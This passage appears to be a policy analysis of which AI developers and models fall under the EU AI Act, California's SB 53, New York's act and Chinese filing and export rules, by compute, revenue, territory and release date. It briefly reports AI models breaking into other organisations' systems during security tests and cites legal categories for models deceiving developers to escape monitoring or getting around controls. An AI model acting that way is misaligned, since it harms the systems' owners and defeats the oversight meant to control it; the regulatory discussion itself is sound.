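| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | Do not apply while nobody offers them in China | None |

The procedures in the table apply only to services that could influence public opinion. A narrow public tool, such as one that only removes background noise, might need neither procedure.

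### What the filing tests

The filing is mainly a check on content. Providers must respect what the measures call core socialist values and prevent output that the authorities prohibit. ABC Color describes these requirements as part of Beijing's wider control of information online. The measures also impose data protection and security duties.

TC260-003 shows how assessors turned this into a test. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also tests whether the model refuses questions it should not answer and accepts ordinary ones.

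The introduction to the same document tells providers to watch for models that deceive people or that copy or modify themselves, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The document sets no test or pass mark for any of these. The American and British institutes' cyber evaluations of Kimi K3 therefore measured something that a Chinese filing is not designed to detect.

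### Rules on capability and compute

Several newer Chinese instruments deal with AI safety more directly, but until October 2026 none tied a binding duty to a model's compute or dangerous abilities. The amended Cybersecurity Law, passed on 28 October 2025, has an article on AI. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* summarises it as combining support for AI development with attention to ethics and to monitoring and assessing risk. As summarised, the article sets no standard against which a developer could measure its model.

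The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, goes further in substance and covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. It is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Under an emergency-response guide from the same month, providers should immediately report serious incidents, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users. The guide grades incidents by their effects, using the same scale for every model.

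The Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's digest for that month. They apply based on how a service behaves towards its users, so they can cover a small companion chatbot but not a far more capable coding model. The CAC's latest notice includes one filed service of this kind. A draft on ethics review from August 2025 is closer to a capability test, as it would require experts to re-examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems. China has no general AI law yet, although the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, called in July for faster work on one.

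The exception is a proposed export rule. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026) explains that the draft covers a large model's core technology if it meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 floating-point operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a "world-leading" level. According to The Straits Times, "world-leading" means ranking among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Other entries are based on dangerous uses. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws with AI.

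The catalogue is still a draft, and its comment period ended on 15 November. But the same announcement ordered companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce from 16 October until the final catalogue takes effect. This duty is already binding, and which large models it covers depends partly on compute. It requires no safety work, and registration is not an export licence. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the purpose of registration is to learn what companies export and guard against potential risks. Exporters decide whether their own technology is on the list.

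California and New York use the same 10^26 FLOP threshold, which no Chinese model is known to have reached, so the parameter condition matters more at present. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 8 trillion training tokens, so the two thresholds are similar for that design. Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the parameter condition, although its training compute is probably below 10^26 FLOP. The Straits Times names Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as another model at that size. DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro are too small and could qualify only through their ranking.

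The Interim Measures require a filing for a public API in China, but probably not for releasing only a model's parameters. Under the export rule, moving a restricted model abroad counts as exporting technology, but giving access through an API, an app or a website does not, according to the ministry's published answers (reproduced in ITHome, 2026). Open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences once the catalogue is final.

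DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 23 October, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, which cites a state media account. DeepSeek's registration is slightly surprising because V4 Pro meets neither numerical condition. The company may have counted itself among the world leaders, registered a newer model or some other listed technology, or registered as a precaution. The rule probably doesn't cover Kimi K3's published parameters, because Moonshot released them eleven weeks before the announcement and, according to ITHome's summary of the notice, the draft excludes technology already in the public domain. Any successor above 2 trillion parameters would have to be registered before its release.

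## Developers caught by only one law because of revenue, territory or release date

China's measures for generative AI don't consider a developer's revenue, while California and New York use it to separate large frontier developers from smaller ones. The two states consider revenue only once a developer starts a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations. No Chinese model is known to have exceeded that threshold, so the revenue test matters to Chinese companies mainly for their next generation of models.

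### Revenue

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are similar open-weight models, with 42 billion and 40 billion active parameters. If each was trained on 33 trillion tokens, its training took about a twelfth of the 10^26 operations above which the Californian and New York laws apply. In that case, neither company has any duties in California or New York, despite Xiaomi's revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year.

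If Xiaomi and Z.ai had both started a training run above 10^26 operations in 2026, Xiaomi would immediately have been a large frontier developer in California because of its phone sales, and would have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Z.ai would have had only the lighter duties, because its 2025 revenue was far below the $500 million threshold.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million) in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to ifeng's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元，同比增长399.7%* (2026). Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that analysts expected sales to rise by 514 per cent to 4.45 billion yuan in 2026, which implies about $108 million for 2025. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) cites a higher J.P. Morgan forecast of 5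 billion yuan (roughly $740 million).

Z.ai's annual recurring revenue was $1.6 billion in August, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying a recent month's recurring sales by twelve, while the state laws use gross revenue for a calendar year.

Z.ai needs another $358 million in revenue in the second half to pass $500 million in 2026, or about $60 million a month. The August figure corresponds to $133 million a month, so the company would pass even if it averaged less than half that. This is uncertain because August revenue was more than five times the monthly average for the first half, and Zaobao reports that first-half revenue was about 30 per cent below analysts' expectations. Even so, Z.ai will probably finish 2026 above $500 million.

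MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, is much closer to the $500 million threshold. MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of $79.0 million for 2025 and $116.6 million for the first half of 2026. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) gives annual recurring revenue of $800 million in August, or about $67 million a month. The company needs to average $64 million a month over the second half to reach the threshold, so its 2026 revenue could end up above or below it.

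No comparable accounts are available for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral. Moonshot and Mistral would each have needed several times the 2025 revenue of Z.ai or MiniMax to pass $500 million that year. That seems unlikely, but 2026 is harder to judge.

| Developer | Latest reported revenue | Large frontier developer if it crossed 10^26 in 2026 | Large frontier developer if it crossed 10^26 in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
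| Z.ai (Zhipu) | $142 million, first half of 2026 | No | Probably |
| MiniMax | $116.6 million, first half of 2026 | No | Could go either way |
| DeepSeek | No public accounts | Depends on affiliates | Depends on affiliates |
| Moonshot | No public accounts | Probably not | Unknown |
| Mistral | No public accounts | Probably not | Unknown |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Over $100 billion a year | Yes | Yes |
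| Xiaomi | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek's entry depends on its affiliates, which can include companies linked to it only through intermediaries, according to the statute's text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. If he controls both, the fund's fees count as DeepSeek's revenue. A fund that manages $10 billion and charges 1 per cent of assets and a fifth of profits earns $500 million in a year when it returns 20 per cent, so a good year for a large fund could decide DeepSeek's status even if DeepSeek sold no tokens.

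Whether a minority investor's revenue counts is less clear. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, has invested in Mistral. Counting either investor's revenue would put the developer far over the threshold. The state laws don't specify what percentage of shares amounts to control, but a minority stake without special voting rights would not normally be enough.

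New York's rules may reveal some of these holdings. According to IRMI, a privately held large frontier developer must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50 per cent or more. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share of the new office's costs, which is trivial for a company of that size.

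The smaller Chinese companies could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $140 million. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $317 million) on research and development and MiniMax spent $297 million, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026). One run would have taken a little under half of either budget. Access to chips is the tighter limit. Z.ai told investors that a shortage of computing resources was holding it back, according to Ekonomim, although its chairman, Liu Debin, also said work had begun on a new generation of models with more parameters.

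Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that obligations rise so sharply at the thresholds that companies may arrange their business to stay just below $500 million in revenue. The affiliate rule blocks the simplest method, putting the laboratory in one subsidiary and the sales in another. The delay in the revenue test is a bigger gap, because a start-up whose revenue jumped in January 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028 and could release several models before then.

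### Territory

The EU test is whether a model is placed on the EU market, regardless of where it was trained. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a provider does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. An open-weight release from China can meet that test. *DeepSeek* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how DeepSeek offered R1 to Europeans both as a download and through an online app.

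Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app within days. The decision concerned personal data and did not stop anyone downloading R1's parameters, so the model stayed on the EU market. For companies that sell through an API, financial accounts can help show whether their models are on that market. MiniMax earned 60.8 per cent of its first-half revenue outside mainland China and says it serves more than 230 countries and regions, which makes it hard to argue that its models are not on the EU market.

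A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU under Article 54 of the Act, unless its model is open-source and outside the stricter tier. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot both posted their models' parameters for anyone to download. DeepSeek needs no representative for R1 if its licence qualifies as open-source, but Moonshot probably needs one for Kimi K3, which very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

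A licence can keep a model off the EU market only if the exclusion is complete. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence that withholds rights to its multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. All the Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. DeepSeek released R1 a few months earlier under the MIT licence, which has no territorial limit. Judging by the licences alone, DeepSeek placed R1 on the EU market, while Meta tried to keep Llama 4 off it.

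Meta's terms make an exception for end users of products that contain the models, so an American company may build Llama 4 into an app and offer it to people in France. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer has kept a model off the EU market only if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use there, including use inside systems meant for that market. If the developer has done so, the company that brings such a system to the EU becomes the provider. Meta's exception makes its exclusion look incomplete, so Meta probably remains the provider once someone offers such an app in the EU.

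Tencent went further with several of its Hunyuan models, whose licences do not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. This is a stronger case for a complete exclusion. A regulator might still ask whether Tencent did anything to enforce the restriction, since copies of open-weight models circulate freely and a licence clause does not prevent downloads.

Meta's clause probably spared it few obligations. The released Llama 4 models have 17 billion active parameters, so each would need about 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Unless the Commission designated them as posing systemic risk, they would fall in the broader tier, which requires a copyright policy and a summary of training data.

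The American laws apply only above 10^26 operations, so the clearest test is a hypothetical successor to Kimi K3 that exceeds that threshold and has parameters anyone can download. Moonshot would have trained the model in China, but New Yorkers could download it and run it at home. The model would then be both deployed and operating in New York, which would satisfy the state's territorial clause. Moonshot would have to issue a transparency report, and it would also have to register if its revenue or that of its affiliates was high enough.

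California's law has no such clause. Cooley notes that Californian courts generally presume that state statutes do not apply outside the state. A court would probably not apply SB 53 to training in Beijing, but offering the model to users in California has a much closer link to the state. The lack of a clause could help a foreign developer argue for a narrow reading.

MultiState suggests that New York's territorial clause could also help the act survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade with other states or regulate business done elsewhere. California's definitions contain no territorial limit, which makes them wider on paper but may also make them easier to challenge.

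Under Davis Wright Tremaine's reading of the New York act, the American companies that host Moonshot's model would have no obligations. IRMI's summary of the registration penalty refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure, which could include hosts. But the act requires the disclosure only from large frontier developers, so Davis Wright Tremaine's narrower reading is more natural. New York would therefore have to pursue Moonshot itself, which may have no office or assets in the state.

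A closed model is easier to keep in one territory than an open one. ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B both exceed the EU's threshold for the stricter tier. If ByteDance offers Doubao-pro only to users in mainland China, it falls under the Chinese filing rules but not the AI Act. Llama falls in the stricter tier because Meta let Europeans download it.

### Release dates

The EU's transition period covers DeepSeek-V3 (released December 2024), DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) until 2 August 2027. Until then, their providers may offer them without the documents that a new model needs, and the Commission cannot yet fine the providers for missing documents.

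By August 2027, DeepSeek must have a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data for V3 and R1. It can probably skip the technical documentation if the licences qualify as free and open-source. CSIS doubted that R1 qualifies for this exemption, because one of the Act's recitals excludes components that a company monetises through personal data. DeepSeek's privacy policy allows wide use of such data. That objection applies more to the app than to the downloadable parameters, since DeepSeek doesn't charge for the parameters or obviously collect personal data through them.

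Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so Meta must also meet the stricter tier's safety duties for it by the same date. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers of older models do not have to retrain them or recover training information when that would be impossible or disproportionately hard, but they must explain the gaps. Meta could stop distributing the model before the deadline, but it could not recall the copies that other people already have, and it is unclear how withdrawing the model would affect Meta's duties.

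OpenAI released GPT-5, a closed flagship model, on 7 August 2025, after the cut-off, so the duties applied from the model's first day in the EU. xAI released Grok 4, also a closed flagship, in July 2025, before the cut-off. It has until August 2027 to comply for that model, even though Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5.

The deadline for later versions of older models is less clear. The Commission treats a developer's further training of its own model as part of one lifecycle, so DeepSeek could argue that V3.2, released in December 2025, is still the model it placed on the market in 2024 and keeps the 2027 deadline. The counterargument is that the extra time was meant for models already in use, and a company could otherwise keep releasing new versions without documentation for two years. DeepSeek would have a much weaker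 case for V4 Pro, which it pre-trained separately.

California and New York have no equivalent deadline for old models, because most of their duties apply to the developer. xAI has trained a model above 10^26 operations, so it has been a frontier developer in California since the law took effect, regardless of when it released Grok 4. Only the transparency report depends on a release. The table assumes that each developer offered its model in the EU from the release date.

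| Model | Released | EU duties apply | Transparency report in California | Transparency report in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | By 2 August 2027 | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | By 2 August 2027 | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | No, released before 2026 | No, released before 2027 |
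| GPT-5 | August 2025 | From release | No, released before 2026 | No, released before 2027 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | From release | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | From release | Yes | No, released before 2027 |

A substantial modification would change the entries for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI released a substantially modified Astra in New York in 2027, it would have to submit a report on that version to the state.

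### Limited and withheld releases

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners under Project Glasswing because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a limited release still counts as deployment in California and New York, neither of which requires a minimum number of users.

New York's definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, according to IRMI. That exception covers a government institute that tests Mythos for dangerous abilities, but not a company that uses Mythos to repair its own software. If training Mythos took more than 10^26 operations, which is likely but unconfirmed, California law required a transparency report from Anthropic when it gave the partners access.

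The EU test gives much the same result if at least one partner can use the model in the EU, because supplying even a few customers counts as supplying the market. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) discusses the restrictions on Mythos as the kind of risk reduction, such as staged access and vetted users, that the EU's guidance recommends for the stricter tier. On that view, limiting a release helps a provider meet its duties but does not take the model outside the Act. If Anthropic had admitted only partners outside the EU, and none of them had used the model there, the Act would probably not have applied.

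Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The American definitions depend on training, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes for California, and OpenAI meets them without releasing this model.

OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for GPT-6.1 Astra as long as it kept the model in-house. Its other duties as a large frontier developer still applied, including assessing the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around its controls. The incidents it must report include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

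Under New York's territorial clause, a model that OpenAI trained elsewhere and kept inside the company is covered only if it operates at least partly in New York, for instance if employees in an office there use it. California's law has no such condition, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

New York's act counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, so two companies that train a model together can be one frontier developer even if neither supplies 10^26 operations alone. This could matter for Cursor, which is training a larger model with SpaceXAI. If that run is meant to take about 4 × 10^26 operations, Cursor already counts as a frontier developer in California, even though it has not yet released a model above the 10^26 threshold.

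The EU's position on withheld models is much less certain. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), Zhang Ying argues that this creates a structural gap, because a finished but unreleased model can already cause harm. She writes that the Commission could try to designate such a model, but it would still be open to dispute whether the provider's duties covered anything it did before release.

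Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats whether the Act covers internally deployed models as an open question and argues for wider coverage. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development only until a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. Apollo Research reads this exemption narrowly, so that research aimed at products stays within the Act. An internal system could also fall under the Act if staff in the EU use it or receive its output.

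The main difficulty is that the Act applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and uses "putting into service" only for AI systems (the complete products built on models). Apollo Research's answer relies on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system. A laboratory that gives its engineers an unreleased coding agent has built the model into a system, so on this reading the duties for models apply.

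But under the same recital, those duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If OpenAI only tested GPT-6.1 Astra, that passage and Article 2(8) suggest that the Act did not apply. If the model wrote much of the code for OpenAI's products, it would be harder for the company to argue that this use was not essential. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding as articles are, so a court could decide either way.

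A later release may also determine whether the rules cover a withheld model. If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra by further training the withheld GPT-6.1, the Commission could treat both as stages in one model's lifecycle and count the compute used for GPT-6.1 towards GPT-6.2 Astra's total. OpenAI would then have to account for GPT-6.1 when meeting its obligations for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Developers that fall under some of the laws and not others

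No named developer is known to fall under the American laws alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all offer models in the EU too, so the only cases under American law alone are an individual withheld model and a hypothetical start-up. The table also includes developers that fall under two sets of laws but not the third. The table describes the position in December 2026, when California's law is in force and New York's is about to take effect.

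| Laws that apply | Developer or model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU only | Mistral (Large 4) | On the EU market and very probably below 10^26; no known public service in mainland China |
| EU only | Meta, for Llama 3.1 405B | Europeans can download it; below 10^26; compliance due by August 2027 |
| China only | ByteDance, for Doubao-pro, if it offers the model only at home | Public service in China; no EU market and well below 10^26 |
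| China only | A Chinese company that runs a public chatbot on Llama for domestic users | Provides the service but did not train the model or offer it in the EU |
| China only | Tencent, for Hunyuan models whose licences leave out the EU | Public services in China; the licence probably keeps these models off the EU market |
| EU and China, not the American laws | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Xiaomi | Models available in both places; no model known to exceed 10^26, so revenue is irrelevant |
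| EU and American laws, not China | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Above 10^26, or probably so for Google's and Anthropic's flagships; no service to the public in mainland China |
| American laws only | OpenAI, for GPT-6.1 Astra while it stays unreleased | Training and internal use are enough in California; the EU test probably needs a release or internal use in a product |
| American laws only | A start-up still training its first model above 10^26 | A frontier developer from the start of the run, with nothing on any market |
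| California only | Any frontier developer until 1 January 2027 | New York's act is not yet in force |

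## Which developers act, or are treated, as covered

Developers know how much compute they used, so their conduct helps check outside estimates. A company that signs EU safety commitments, reports an incident to the European Commission or registers in New York is acting as if the law covers it. Which companies regulators choose to question is also evidence. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company may adopt safety measures for commercial reasons, and a regulator may question a company before deciding which rules apply to it.

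### The EU code of practice

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), 13 independent experts drew it up and signing is voluntary. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few with systemic-risk models. Signatories can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following the code, and other providers have to do so by other means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives even a company unsure of its tier a reason to sign.

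In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Its choice fits the estimates for its models. Grok 4 is far above 10^25 FLOP, and xAI accepted the one chapter written for models of that size.

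Meta declined to sign. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi, but Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature suggest that companies had a choice.

No major Chinese developer is on the list. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent are all missing. They could still join, since the code has no signing deadline. The Commission also warns that new signatures may take time to appear.

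According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that has no systemic-risk model and does not intend to develop one may still sign the safety chapter if it specifies the models concerned, so a signature does not prove that a company has such a model. Apart from the note about xAI, the list does not show who signed which chapters, so the presence of a small developer such as Pleias is almost no evidence of its tier. The Act imposes the same duties on providers that do not sign the code.

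The table compares the compute estimates with the list of signatories.

| Developer | Compute against the EU's 10^25 line | Code of practice | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra almost certainly above | Signed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 almost certainly above | Signed | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon very probably above | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4 above | Safety chapter only | Yes, on safety |
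| Mistral | Large 4 probably above | Signed | Yes, but the signature would also fit a model below the line |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B above | Declined | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 very probably above | Not on the list | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max probably above | Not on the list | No |
| Cursor | Composer 2 and 2.5 above, on the company's own percentages | Not on the list | No |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro above | Not on the list | Depends on whether it offers the model in the EU |
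| DeepSeek | V3 below, V4 Pro on the line | Not on the list | Unclear |
| Z.ai | GLM-4 probably above, GLM-5.3 probably below | Not on the list | Unclear |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro probably below | Not on the list | Yes |

### Developers whose compute and conduct disagree

Moonshot released Kimi K3 after the EU duties began, so it had to notify the Commission if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not publish these notifications, so Moonshot may have sent one without the public knowing. It may instead believe that K3 is below the threshold, although estimates of the training compute suggest that K3 is probably above it.

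The evidence that Alibaba exceeds the threshold is weaker, because Epoch AI's estimate of Qwen3-Max's training compute is speculative, and the model would be at the threshold if the true figure were a third lower. Either way, Alibaba is a provider in the broader tier because it releases open Qwen models that Europeans can download.

Cursor's absence from the safety chapter's signatories is more surprising, because the company supplied the percentages that put Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 above 10^25 FLOP. But it has no reason to sign if it believes that it did not itself modify Kimi K2.5, or that a coding model is not general-purpose.

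Meta's refusal doesn't conflict with the law, because Meta may choose its own way of showing compliance and its deadline for Llama 3.1 405B is still August 2027.

### What providers tell the Commission

The European Commission knows more about these companies than it publishes. It says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. Since 2025 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It describes these as its first tool of choice, ahead of formal powers.

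The dialogues did not always go smoothly. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. A provider with no published summary may therefore well be one of the largest.

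In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that links to the outlet's earlier report. The notification is better evidence than a signature that OpenAI acts as a provider in the stricter tier, because the Act requires only providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. It also suggests that OpenAI did not insist on a narrow reading of the Act that exempts testing before release, though OpenAI may have reported the attack simply to keep good relations with the regulator.

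### The Commission's first information requests

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers in late August 2026, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, which is consistent with a Euractiv report on 26 August that they had gone out that week. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August, a date that may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published that weekend.

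The Commission sent requests to two groups, one of which was developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked these developers how they protect their models, including from theft by people or by AI, and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the Commission enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

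The other group received questions about copyright and training data. These companies had either not published the required summary of their training content or not answered informal questions about copyright.

Accounts also differ on how many companies received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq report more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, while AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said in October that the safety requests went to about 10 companies and the copyright requests to about 20. Those figures add up to roughly AFP's total, so "more than 30" probably covers both groups.

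In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission's information requests had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). She did not name the Chinese firms or say which questions they received. In August a Commission spokesman had said only that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

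If Moonshot was one of the 10 or so companies in the safety group, the Commission probably thinks Kimi K3 is in the stricter tier. If it was in the copyright group, the request only confirms that Moonshot is a provider with a model on the EU market. The same goes for DeepSeek and V4 Pro, which is so close to the threshold that the Commission's view would be more informative than another outside estimate.

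A company's models could be in the stricter tier even if the company were absent from the safety group. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests even though both had signed the code, perhaps because both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The two companies were still under scrutiny in late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the Commission's questions to them about safety incidents among its main items.

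### What a request means in law

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the documents it needs to check compliance, so a request for information does not mean the Commission has found that a model poses systemic risk. The legal basis covers the duties of both the broader tier (Article 53) and the stricter tier (Article 55). AFP calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

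Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, so the recipients, but not the public, know whether the Commission relied on Article 55. Adversarial testing and protection against theft are duties of the stricter tier, so the Commission probably regards at least some of the companies in the safety group as having systemic-risk models. But a recipient can reply that its model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would then have to check the figure or consider designating the model.

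The binding force of the first requests is less clear than press coverage suggests. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the Act's rules for AI systems don't require a company to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Mondaq says a provider risks a fine under Article 101 if it ignores a request. Euractiv describes an intermediate position in which companies must answer, but the Commission sends a second request before it fines anyone. A company that missed the first deadline was therefore probably not at immediate risk of a fine.

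If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. An evaluation could also give the Commission the capability evidence it needs for a designation, which it would otherwise have to get from bodies such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Companies that build products on a model can push the Commission in the same direction by complaining under Article 89(2) of the Act that the provider has broken the rules, including those on systemic risk. For example, a European company that builds on Kimi K3 could complain that Moonshot has not assessed the model's risks. The AI Office would have to consider K3's tier to deal with the complaint, though the complaint would not settle the tier.

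### No official list of systemic-risk models

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires, or to have designated any model. This is unlikely to be for lack of candidates, since providers have been sending it information since 2025. The Act requires it to respect trade secrets and confidential information when it publishes the list, which could slow the work and may mean that the list gives names without compute figures.

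The duties apply even though the list is missing, because neither the presumption nor the duty to notify depends on it. The gap most affects outsiders who need to know another company's tier. For example, a company that wants to fine-tune Mistral Large 4 cannot tell which threshold for modifiers applies, so it has to ask Mistral or guess.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation six months after the decision at the earliest, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

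### Documents under California's SB 53

California has no official list of covered developers and plans none. Each company publishes its framework and transparency reports on its own website, so finding out which companies cite SB 53 means checking each one. The estimates that put Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra above 10^26 operations are based on evidence about chips and training time, not on any declaration the developers made under SB 53.

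A company that said it had published a framework to comply with SB 53 would come close to admitting that it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. But the framework covers the developer as a whole, so it would not show which model exceeds that threshold or whether its training is finished.

A framework that doesn't refer to the law is much weaker evidence that a developer is acting as covered. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, and a company whose largest model was trained with well under 10^26 operations can publish one to reassure customers. Transparency reports have the same problem, because a system card can serve as one and developers published system cards long before any law required them.

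A report can fully comply with the law without saying how much compute was used to train a model. The report contents that Davis Wright Tremaine lists for New York, whose rules closely follow California's, do not include training compute, and neither do the extra summaries that large frontier developers must add. Developers have little reason to volunteer the figure, since competitors could use it to work out the model's size.

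GPT-6 Astra should still be a useful test, because Californian law almost certainly required a transparency report at its release. But OpenAI could have complied fully by publishing a system card that didn't mention SB 53, which would not show whether it considers the model covered.

### New York's list from 2027

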